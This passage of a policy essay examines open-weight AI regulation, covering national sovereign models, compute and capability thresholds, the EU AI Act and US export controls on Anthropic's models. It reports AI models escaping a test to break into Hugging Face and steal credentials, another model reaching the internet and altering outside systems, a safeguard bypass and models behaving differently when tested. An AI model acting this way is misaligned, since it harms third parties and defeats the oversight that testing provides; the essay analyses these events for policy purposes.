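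Ukraine chose Google's open-weight Gemma for its national model. A Ukrainian contribution to a Tony Blair Institute report explains the choice by defining sovereignty as "owning the adaptation layer". This means Ukraine can train the model on its own court records and schoolbooks, run it on its own computers and keep it running whatever Google does next. CNAS (2026) likewise argued to American policymakers in April that open models let other countries build on US technology without needing continued access to US servers.

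The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* objects that adopting Chinese open weights swaps one dependency for another. The new dependency is milder, because China can't withdraw weights that a ministry in Cairo already has. But China can influence the model's output on Taiwan and stop supplying new versions. The House committees mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

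American supply is uncertain as well, so a country that relies on open weights still depends on decisions made by companies in California and Hangzhou. Meta released its flagship Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026, and Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* warned in May that countries building on open models might soon have fewer to choose from. In August Meta published a smaller open-weight model and promised to release Spark's weights too, according to NDTV.

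About 40 per cent of the model projects CNAS tracks now train from scratch for this reason. Two-thirds of those models have fewer than 70 billion weights, and all of them are far behind the frontier. The foreign models that projects often build on, such as Llama and Gemma, are also much weaker than the best models. A limit on the most capable releases would therefore affect almost none of today's national projects.

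A law that keeps open models a fixed distance behind the frontier could later hurt countries with no frontier laboratory. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* treats the future gap between frontier laboratories and open models as one of the main uncertainties facing governments. If open models stay close, a country can manage without frontier models. If the law holds them back as the frontier advances, a national model good enough for tax offices in 2026 may be of little use to the same country's hospitals or army in 2030. A fair limit would have to loosen as defences improve, and countries with no frontier laboratory would want some say in when that happens.

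### Hugging Face and the models that refused

The letter's signatories argue that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability. Their best example was from that same month.

In July 2026 AI agents broke into part of Hugging Face's internal systems, taking many thousands of separate actions, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). They uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes such files, which let them run their own code on one of the company's machines. Over a weekend they collected passwords and access keys and moved into several internal clusters. On 21 July, five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that the attackers were two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one, which had escaped from a test (Sherman, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China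 AI interdependence*, 2026).

Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses language models to sort real alarms from noise, had detected the break-in. To work out what the agents had done, the security team had to go through a log of more than 17,000 events. It first sent the material to leading closed models, which CBS News names as Claude Opus and Fable, through their commercial services. The log was full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests.

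The team turned to GLM-5.2, the open-weight model from Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. With its help they reconstructed the timeline, identified the stolen credentials and separated real damage from decoys in hours, rather than the usual days. The stolen credentials listed in the log stayed within Hugging Face, whereas they would have gone to an outside provider if a hosted model had accepted the job.

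Later accounts slightly exaggerate the model's role. Daily Sabah, citing Nvidia, writes that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 and stopped the attack, but Hugging Face describes using the model only for the investigation. The company also says that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advises other defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and to have it ready before they need it.

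The episode is good evidence that defenders benefit from open weights, because a legitimate security team urgently needed help and got it from an open model after the best closed ones failed. It is weaker evidence against limiting the release of the most capable models, because GLM-5.2 was good enough despite being months behind the frontier. The closed providers could also have solved most of the problem by approving Hugging Face's security team in advance and relaxing the filters for its account, although Hugging Face would then have had to send the log outside its own systems.

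The attack also does not support the view that closed models are safe. The models that broke in were closed, and their developer was testing them at the time, so a limit on publishing weights would not have prevented the break-in.

### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

Amodei's reply for Anthropic disputes the letter's broader claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers.

Both sides can cite events since July. In late September and early October, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within a few days. According to public reports that the House committees cite, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China that ran on a DeepSeek model. Hugging Face used the same sort of model for defence, to investigate an intrusion.

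In software, much depends on who searches first. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and a thorough search with a good model has an 80 per cent chance of finding each one. If only attackers search, they find about 80 ways in. If the program's developer searches first and fixes what it finds, about 20 flaws remain, and an equally good, independent search by attackers turns up

0.8 × 20 = 16

of them. If both sides use the same model, they will tend to find the same flaws, so the attackers will probably find fewer than 16.

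The fixes protect only people who install them. If a third of users haven't updated, all 80 of the original flaws still work against them, and attackers can use the published fixes to find those flaws. A large software company with automatic updates can end up much safer. A town hall running ten-year-old software, with nobody in charge of security, gains nothing from a better model and is at greater risk when others have one.

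Amodei is right that the answer isn't the same everywhere, and the signatories are right that defenders need strong models. In the example, though, all the benefit comes from the developer having the model early and none from attackers having it too, so defenders' need for a model is not by itself a reason to publish it.

### Early access for defenders

In April 2026, Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it considered the model too capable at hacking for general release. By September, according to the House committees, an American developer had reported that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks at a comparable level. The selected organisations had about five months to find and fix flaws before anyone could download something similar.

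For flaws in widely used software, early access should provide most of the benefit. A fairly small number of companies and volunteer projects write the browsers, operating systems and shared code that everyone else relies on, and their fixes reach millions of people who never use the model. A government or developer can list these companies and projects.

Limiting access to a list of approved defenders works less well for small or little-known ones. A regional hospital, a small company under attack or a volunteer who maintains an obscure piece of code is unlikely to be on anybody's list. Even Hugging Face, a central company in the AI industry, was locked out when it needed access. ORF Middle East adds that the White House became involved in deciding who could use Mythos, which made access a question of sovereignty for other countries. A bank in Seoul may have to wait for an American official's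 approval, although it needs protection as much as a bank in Chicago does.

Wider lists would help, as would approving security teams before an emergency. Some defenders, such as national teams that respond to cyberattacks, could hold the weights themselves under strict conditions. But each additional holder is another place the weights can leak from, so this can't extend to every hospital and town hall. Those institutions would have to rely on hosted models with properly designed exceptions, or on open models a little behind the best.

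Early access to a restricted model, combined with older open models, could give defenders against hacking most of the benefit they would get if its weights were published. But once someone publishes comparable weights, withholding the restricted model from ordinary defenders mainly helps their attackers.

### Biology

Amodei's main example of an imbalance between attack and defence is biology. He says that defending against a weaponised virus would take years even in the best case, and points to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into use.

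A biologist with a strong model might design a promising vaccine as fast as a programmer fixes a software flaw, but others must then test it on people, manufacture billions of doses and persuade the public to take them. A better model speeds up the design, which already took less time than these later steps. Although the first Covid-19 vaccines won approval unusually quickly, within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence, millions of people died before most of the world received a dose.

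The preparations that help most, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring sewage for new viruses and stockpiling masks, depend mainly on money and organisation, and don't require the public to have a frontier model's weights.

The defenders who could make good use of such a model are also easier to identify. Vaccine developers and public health laboratories are established institutions, and most already work under safety rules, so vetted access would suit them better than it suits the world's software maintainers. It would disadvantage legitimate biologists outside those institutions, especially in poorer countries, where a researcher studying a local disease might find it hard to get approval from a committee in San Francisco or London.

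It is still uncertain how much models help attackers. If they help little, withholding the weights would hinder biologists without protecting anyone. If tests before release find that a model can give serious help with biological weapons, the defensive argument for releasing weights with that ability is very weak.

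## Limits set by training compute or by tested ability

The sixth premise of the argument for limits is that a law would keep dangerous weights from the people who would misuse them, without unacceptable downsides. Hardly anyone wants to restrict every model, so such a law needs a threshold that separates the models it covers from the rest. Governments have mostly set that threshold by the amount of computing used in training. The main alternative is to test what the model can do.

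A useful threshold covers dangerous models and excludes the others. Officials also have to be able to apply it before release, since they can't recall a published model that turns out to exceed it. Meeting both requirements is hard. Training compute is easy to measure but indicates little about how dangerous a model is. Tests are a better indicator, but they take skilled work and can give the wrong answer.

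### Counting operations

Compute thresholds count operations, which are single additions or multiplications. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per token for each weight the model uses: two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustment. So

operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × training tokens.

Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights per token. Its training would pass 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) after about 16 trillion tokens, and 10²⁶ after 160 trillion. Developers of large open models reported training on roughly 15 to 40 trillion tokens in 2024 and 2025. If Moonshot used a similar number, Kimi K3 is probably above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and below the threshold of 10²⁶ that the United States chose in 2025.

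Compute became the usual measure because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable, and because a developer knows the figure before training starts. Large training runs are also expensive and hard to hide. If a data-centre chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for two dollars an hour, 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million and 10²⁵ cost about $14 million. Few organisations can afford to spend $140 million, so a regulator would have only a small number to monitor.

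The link between compute and ability weakens as training methods improve. Suppose better methods halve the operations needed for a given ability every year. A model trained in January 2027 with just under the compute limit set in January 2025 would then be about as capable as one trained with four times that limit when it was set. Toh and Jain therefore want a large training run to be enough to bring a model under stricter rules, but they do not want a small one to exempt it.

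Distillation is a bigger problem, because a small model trained on the outputs of one that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train may need only a fiftieth as many and still gain much of the larger model's ability. A regulator could add the larger model's operations to the smaller one's, but would first have to prove which model's outputs the smaller one was trained on. US officials accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to make Kimi K3. Moonshot denied it, and Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's view that the dates made any influence from Fable 5 unlikely.

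The number of operations used in training also does not indicate what a model learned. Leaving hazardous biology out of the training data hardly changes that number, and a specialised model of viral genomes could be dangerous even if it were trained with a small fraction of 10²⁵ operations.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned chips, but companies would also need a licence to export the weights of a closed-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or to transfer them within a foreign country. BIS considered training compute a reasonable proxy for performance, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). The rule's preamble, excerpted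 in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), cites fears that advanced models would help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, support hacking and enable mass surveillance.

Under this rule on transferring weights, BIS would normally refuse a licence unless the recipient had its headquarters in the United States or one of 18 partner countries. Companies from those countries did not need a licence if they kept the weights out of arms-embargoed states such as China and stored them securely. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, lists the security conditions, which include storage devices that no other organisation uses, vetted staff and server rooms without windows. Any connection through which someone could copy out the weights within six months had to be narrow and carefully reviewed.

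The threshold was meant for future models. Perkins Coie said it was about double the compute used to train the most advanced models at the time. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) reports that BIS knew of no model that met the criteria but expected some soon.

The rule did not cover open weights. *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes BIS's explanation that the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish weights without a licence "currently outweigh" the risks. A company with a sufficiently large model would have needed a licence to send one copy to a firm in Brazil, but could have posted the file for the whole world without one. This looks odd, but it is consistent with how US export law already treated published technology. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) says there was no known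 open-weight model above the rule's threshold of 10²⁶ operations at the time.

The rule also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, even above 10²⁶ operations, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains. Law firms describe the comparison differently. In WilmerHale's account, BIS would compare the operations needed to train each model. In Perkins Coie's, the threshold was the smallest number of operations that could match the best open model's performance. If the best open model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations but a developer could now match it with 1.5 × 10²⁶, a closed model that took 2 × 10²⁶ would be exempt on WilmerHale's reading and controlled on Perkins Coie's.

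On either reading, a Chinese laboratory could have loosened American export controls by publishing a large enough model. This has some logic, since there is little point in restricting a model weaker than one anybody can download. But it builds the drifting baseline of marginal risk into law, because each open release would have freed more closed models for export. MIRI, a research institute concerned with catastrophic AI risk, supported the framework in its *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* but asked BIS to change how it defined controlled models in relation to open ones. It also raised the issues of algorithmic progress and the rule's focus on initial training.

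The rule also had a test for closed models that companies built from open ones. Perkins Coie says BIS would control such a model if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 per cent of the total, whichever was higher. WilmerHale gives 10²⁵ operations or 10 per cent. If a company added 3 × 10²⁵ operations to an open model that had taken 2 × 10²⁶, the result would be exempt under Perkins Coie's figures but controlled under WilmerHale's.

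Both limits are too high to catch the kind of fine-tuning that makes a model dangerous. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* used 305 million tokens to try to restore biology knowledge that had been filtered out of the model's training data. On a model the size of Kimi K3, that would take about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 1/50,000 of the lower of the two limits. Measuring compute can show whether a company has substantially rebuilt a model, but not whether someone has removed its safeguards.

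The weights control had no practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. A year later it still had not rescinded it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision from Congress's audit office, found that the rule remained legally in effect but unenforced. Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters that the department had withdrawn a planned rule on AI chip exports in March without giving a reason.

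### Europe's lower line

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Unlike the American rule, this presumption applies to models with open weights.

Under the Act, developers of open-weight models below the threshold don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, provided they use a free and open-source licence and publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. They must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

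The exemption does not cover models above the threshold. Tse and colleagues list the main duties for developers of open models with systemic risk: evaluating the model, testing it against deliberate attacks, reporting serious incidents and maintaining cybersecurity. A model above the threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk, so its developer can argue that it is safe enough to escape these duties. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, which gives regulators a way to deal with distillation.

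Some open-weight models don't qualify for the exemption, whatever their size. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude models whose licences require separate commercial terms for particular uses. Kimi K3's licence requires a separate agreement from large businesses that sell access to models, so Kimi K3 probably doesn't qualify.

The Act does not forbid developers from publishing the weights of powerful models. Its Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to compliance, acknowledges that developers will struggle to monitor a model after release. Özcan and colleagues report that the Code encourages them to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users. This is sensible, but people with the weights can often remove the safeguards.

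The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of models on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Act has allowed the Commission to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model. For open weights, such an order might stop European companies from offering the model, but it would not erase the copies people already have.

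A company that modifies someone else's model can become its legal provider. According to Tse and colleagues, this depends on whether the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines set a compute threshold for this, normally a third of the compute used to train the original model. As with the American thresholds, someone could restore a dangerous ability with far less compute.

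### Testing before release

The obvious way to regulate models by what they can do is to test them. Anthropic's proposal of July 2026 would require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and exempt smaller developers. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), calls this the right structure. It thinks a threshold based on ability is easier to justify in law than one based on openness, since regulators generally care about foreseeable harm. But it notes that a rich laboratory can absorb the cost of testing more easily than a small open-source team, and says AI laboratories should not set the thresholds alone.

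The exemption for smaller developers could cover a small team that distils a capable model, even though its model is as dangerous as a large company's. Exempting weak models instead is circular, because someone has to test a model to find out that it is weak. A workable scheme would probably first screen models by compute and scores on standard benchmarks, then run the expensive tests only on those flagged by either measure.

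Several bodies could run the tests. Just Security reports that the proposed Great American AI Act would have CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, oversee a network of vetted auditors. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested an industry body like FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. Just Security would ideally prefer a neutral international agency whose results every government accepts. All these schemes would test whether models can help with hacking or biological weapons, and whether they can escape human control.

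Testing need not take long. The British and American governments published results from testing Kimi K3's hacking ability a week after Moonshot launched it as a hosted model, and before the weights came out. A law could require developers to give testers access to a hosted version before releasing the weights. A full assessment would take longer, since testers would also have to cover biology and retrain the model as an attacker would.

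In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) responds to the objection that testing an open model is pointless because people can strip out its safeguards afterwards by noting that people can also get around the safeguards of closed models, through distillation or fine-tuning. This is true but does little to answer the objection, because the host of a closed model can still close accounts and patch the model. A better answer is to test the model with its refusals already removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues consider such worst-case testing necessary before an open release. They would repeat the relevant tests whenever the developer materially changes the model's training, tools or method of release.

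A legal limit also needs a pass mark, and a test with few attempts applies it unreliably. Suppose a model fails if it completes a simulated network attack in more than a fifth of its attempts. A model whose true success rate is 30 per cent should fail, but it has a 38 per cent chance of passing if the test has only ten attempts. With 100 attempts, the chance drops to about 2 per cent. UK AISI paid $46 for a full run with GLM-5.2, so 100 attempts at that price would cost $4,600, a trivial sum for a frontier developer. More attempts would not correct for a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test, or for testers who fail to find the best way to use it.

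Under Just Security's proposal, a model that fails could not enter the US market, and one that passed could be removed if later tests found a flaw. The government could go further with an American developer and forbid publication, although the courts might treat that as a prior restraint, an order that blocks speech in advance. A foreign developer can publish at home regardless of the American test result. Just Security argues that China would have little ground to object to being tested, since it screens AI models for political content before they reach the Chinese public.

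MacCarthy accepts that mandatory tests would need to be backed by a ban. Critics reply that weights spread around the world in minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding companies. MacCarthy compares their argument to the claim that gun laws disarm only the law-abiding, and notes that governments ban copyright infringement and child sexual abuse material without expecting perfect compliance. Most people would get a banned model from a site such as Hugging Face or run it on a large cloud service, and US law can reach both.

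MacCarthy's answer is persuasive about ordinary users but weaker about the people a limit is meant to stop. Unlike a gun, a file can be shared without giving it up, and one skilled attacker with a copy may be enough to cause serious harm. A ban would make the largest models awkward to run, because few people own 64 data-centre chips, but it would do much less to stop people running a model that fits on a single server. MacCarthy concedes that offshore services are a real gap and wants the United States and China to close it together.

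### The voluntary American review

The US government adopted a much weaker version of testing in August 2026. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, companies can choose to submit closed models before release, and the government reviews them under agreed security terms. The White House did not plan to publish the framework. Axios reports that the framework explicitly rules out any reading that would restrict open models once released.

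The framework does not cover Chinese open-weight models because it leaves out open models and relies on developers wanting the US government's goodwill, which matters little to Chinese developers. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that it was "never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen" (Qwen is Alibaba's family of models). Officials were separately considering restrictions on Chinese models.

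MacCarthy's best argument against exempting open models from review is based on two versions of Meta's Muse Spark. During a hacking test, the closed version 1.1 reached the internet because the testing company had misconfigured the environment, and it altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. It makes little sense to exempt a model from review because its developer intends to give up control of it.

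The exclusion gives developers a reason to publish weights, though perhaps a weak one, since companies could decline the review anyway. MacCarthy says the framework is voluntary in name only, because the government can threaten export controls or other action against a company that refuses. If he is right, publishing the weights might spare a developer some of that pressure. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser on AI, told Axios that the policy could also help Chinese open-source companies. As of August, when MacCarthy wrote, Congress had not made any such review permanent or mandatory.

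### Tiers, delays and licensed holders

A rule can allow levels of access between a ban and full release. Toh and Jain propose that regulators sort AI systems into three tiers. Anyone could download the weights of systems for learning. More capable systems, for research and business, would require registration and identity checks that become stricter as ability rises. Only vetted organisations would have access to frontier systems, with their use logged, and the public could not download the weights.

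A model's tier depends on four things: its abilities, how independently it acts, how serious a mistake would be in its field, and its purpose and safety record. It goes in the highest tier that any of these indicates, so a developer can't escape the rules by calling a powerful model educational.

The scheme would restrict more than frontier models if regulators applied it strictly. A system moves towards the top tier if it can work for long periods with authority to act, and anyone who downloads a capable model can add software that lets it do this. Regulators could also provisionally move a model up a tier if people can remove its safeguards, as they can with nearly every open-weight model today.

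Özcan and colleagues suggest letting only credentialed researchers download the most capable models. They compare this to UK Biobank, which gives approved scientists access to medical and genetic data under security rules. Other researchers could use a sandbox, a controlled environment where they can experiment with a model but can't copy its weights.

Copies held under licence can still leak. In the earlier example, fifty hospitals had a 40 per cent chance of at least one leak in a year. If strict security cut each hospital's risk from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the chance of a leak would be

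1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9 per cent.

The storage conditions in the AI Diffusion Rule could serve as a draft of such security requirements. Few hospitals could meet them, so a licensing scheme would better suit national laboratories and large companies.

The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai combines several of these ideas. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones:

- Green: the risk is broadly acceptable even if someone maliciously retrains the model, and the developer can publish the weights.
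- Yellow: the developer releases the model in stages, to approved users, or through a hosted service while it considers whether to publish.
- Red: the developer suspends the release.

The zone depends on the settings in which people will use the model, who might misuse it, what a well-resourced attacker could make it do, and how well society can withstand the harm.

Tse and colleagues give Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as an example of choosing the right release channel. Security partners tested the model first, then more people got access, and Z.ai published the weights after finishing its evaluations. But the published model refused none of Irregular's attack scenarios, so releasing a model in stages does not by itself move it from yellow to green.

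The framework is more useful as advice to developers than as law. It gives no numerical thresholds and calls for a "holistic judgment" of the four factors, so two honest assessors could put the same model in different zones. It also leaves out the risk of models escaping human control, citing a lack of substantial evidence that open release increases that risk. The American proposals for mandatory testing do cover loss of control.

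### One model under six rules

Suppose an American company has trained a model called Larch with 6 × 10²⁵ operations. It is better at hacking than any open-weight model and about six months behind the best closed ones. The company filtered hazardous biology out of the training data, but an attacker could remove the model's refusals in an afternoon. The company wants to publish the weights under a free licence.

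| Rule | If the company publishes the weights | If it keeps them closed |
|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, if enforced | No licence needed, because open weights are exempt | No licence needed, because Larch is below 10²⁶ operations |
| EU AI Act | Systemic-risk duties apply, but publication is legal | The same duties apply |
| US review of August 2026 | Larch is outside the review | The company may submit Larch |
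| Mandatory testing | Allowed on the US market only if Larch passes | The same |
| Three tiers of access | Probably forbidden, because Larch is near the frontier | Access for vetted organisations only |
| Green, yellow and red zones | Probably yellow, so staged or restricted release first | More leeway, because the host can filter and ban |

The rules disagree most about whether publishing the weights should bring more scrutiny or less. The AI Diffusion Rule and the August review exempt open models, while the tiers and zones treat them more strictly. The stricter treatment fits the evidence better, because a host can correct a mistake about Larch only while its weights are unpublished. The exemptions make more sense as industrial policy to keep American open models competitive than as a judgment about danger.

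If the company had produced the same abilities with 6 × 10²⁴ operations, by distilling a larger model, the EU would no longer presume that Larch posed a systemic risk, and Larch would be classified that way only if the Commission designated it. Mandatory tests would give the same result if the initial screen used benchmark scores as well as compute. If the company had used 2 × 10²⁶ operations and kept the weights closed, the AI Diffusion Rule would have required a licence for many exports of the weights, unless somebody had already published a more powerful model.

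If the company were in Hangzhou, the United States could use a test to keep Larch off the American market, but it could not stop the company from publishing the model.

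## Limits set by nationality: export controls and bans on foreign models

Some rules depend on who receives a model or who made it, regardless of its capabilities. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to its two newest models. Within six weeks, US officials were also discussing how to stop Americans from using Chinese models.

### How US export law works

The Export Administration Regulations are the main American rules on exporting civilian goods, software and technical knowledge with possible military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that issued the AI Diffusion Rule, administers them. According to the bureau's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, they cover almost everything in the United States and everything of American origin abroad. An exporter needs a licence only if a more specific rule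 requires one for the item, the destination, the recipient or the intended use.

Sending a file to another country is an export, just as shipping a disk is. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States also legally counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export." U.S. citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons. If an Indian engineer on a work visa opens a controlled weights file in San Francisco, the employer has probably exported it to India.

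The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally publishes a list of controlled items, but it can also privately notify a single company that it now needs a licence for particular exports. These "is informed" letters take effect at once, without public consultation. BIS can send one if it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will end up in military intelligence work in countries such as China, Russia or Venezuela. It reviews licence applications in these cases with a presumption of denial, so a letter requiring a licence is close to a ban.

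Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the export regulations do not cover unclassified technology or software that has been published, meaning that anyone can get it and pass it on without restriction. Posting it on a public website is enough. The AI Diffusion Rule exempted open weights on the same principle. A download open only to approved applicants probably would not qualify.

The exclusion has two exceptions. Some encryption software stays controlled after publication, and so do files that a machine can use to make a gun's frame or receiver. BIS could try to add dangerous model weights as a third exception, but a court might then have to decide whether the rule violated free speech rights.

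### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to selected partners doing defensive security work. On 12 June, the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees.

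The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company therefore switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, who could lawfully have kept using them.

Lutnick did not explain the security concern in detail. It apparently began when researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, giving the government's side, said the technique made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow bypass that turned up a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known.

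Anthropic later reported that eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same attack code Fable 5 had produced. If so, foreigners could still get from other models any dangerous capability the order denied them. But Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a strong interest in that result.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July that the government had assessed the risk itself, according to S&P Global (2026). He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter before it went out, and said the law did not require them to. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that major policy increasingly takes the form of private letters to single companies.

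Whoever is right about the bypass, restricting access by nationality was a strange way to deal with it. The order would have left Americans with access, and an American criminal can use a trick that defeats a model's safeguards as easily as a foreign criminal can.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June the department dropped the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. It had also promised government testers earlier access to future models. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on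 Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that the department reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if Anthropic fails to keep its commitments or circumstances change.

The order therefore worked better as leverage than as an export control. In 18 days the government got a patch and a set of promises. Kessler told Congress that other companies now know BIS has tools to limit the spread of their models if they don't cooperate. But this kind of pressure works only on a company that can still switch its model off.

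### Is using a hosted model an export?

The order's legality depends on what Anthropic would have been exporting. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) considers three possibilities: the weights, the model's outputs, and any access to the running model.

Export law applies most clearly to model weights, because the weights file is itself the technology. People who use a hosted model never receive that file, so a control on the weights alone would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers the company would need to fix the safeguards.

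It is less clear that the controls cover a model's outputs. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that explains how to build a controlled hacking tool might count. But in his letter, Lutnick named the two models without specifying any kind of answer. Concern about attack code hardly justifies cutting off someone in Lisbon who wants help with a spreadsheet, unless filters can't separate the two kinds of request.

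The remaining question is whether access counts as an export, and BIS's own past advice makes that harder for the government to argue. In 2014 it advised that letting customers use software online is not an export of the software as long as they don't download it, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). In 2016 it explained that merely potential access to technology is not a release, because such access reveals nothing. A Fable 5 user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the weights or the source code, so Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes calling this a release as "a considerable stretch".

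Congress has also acted as if BIS lacks this power. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control foreigners' use of American technology over a network. Its sponsors mainly wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips they cannot buy, but the wording is broad enough to cover hosted models too. In March the bill was still in a Senate committee.

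The government's best argument rests on distillation: if someone can reproduce much of a model's ability by asking it enough questions, access may be nearly as good as a copy. The Harvard Law Review answers that people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with difficulty, yet the regulations don't treat giving the program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. This is a good reply on the text of the rules, but given Anthropic's own complaints about industrial-scale copying, the practical risk may be greater than the comparison suggests. Still, distillation takes an enormous number of queries, and a host can look for that pattern without excluding every foreigner.

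Another weakness of the letter was that one of the provisions Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, while the order covered every foreign national, including citizens of close allies. The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in federal court in Washington on 23 June. The department withdrew the order a week later, so the court may never have to rule on it.

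If the government's view of access is right, American export law can apply to hosted models, over which developers have the most control, but not to published weights.

### Sorting users by passport

A host can usually guess a user's country from the internet connection, but nationality is much harder to determine. Going by location would misidentify a French student in Boston as American and an American on holiday in Berlin as German. Many users also reach a model through another company's product, so the developer sees only that company's account. After the order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised that AI developers and their customers would have to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality.

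If a host with 100 million users, 60 million of them foreign, introduced a passport check that was right 99 per cent of the time, the check would still admit 600,000 foreigners and shut out 400,000 Americans. Worse, the foreigners admitted would include many of those who tried hardest to cheat. Anthropic's chikungunya and Alibaba cases both involved organised users of that kind. A determined group can also pay an American to open an account.

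A host that discovers a customer lied about their nationality can at least close the account, but a developer that lets only Americans download its weights can't take back a copy once someone has it. If 1,000 foreigners apply and the nationality check wrongly approves 1 per cent of them, ten get a file they can keep and share.

The partial reopening of 26 June suggests a more practical approach. The government approved named organisations together with their foreign staff, so nobody had to check millions of passports. Such a list suits power companies and software firms, but it leaves out the small defenders who had trouble getting early access to Mythos Preview.

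Rules based on nationality also hurt the developer. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) report in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at leading American laboratories were born abroad, and conclude that the order shut out most of the laboratories' engineers. This overstates the effect, because many people born abroad are now citizens or permanent residents. But losing even a fifth of the staff would badly slow a team trying to repair a safeguard.

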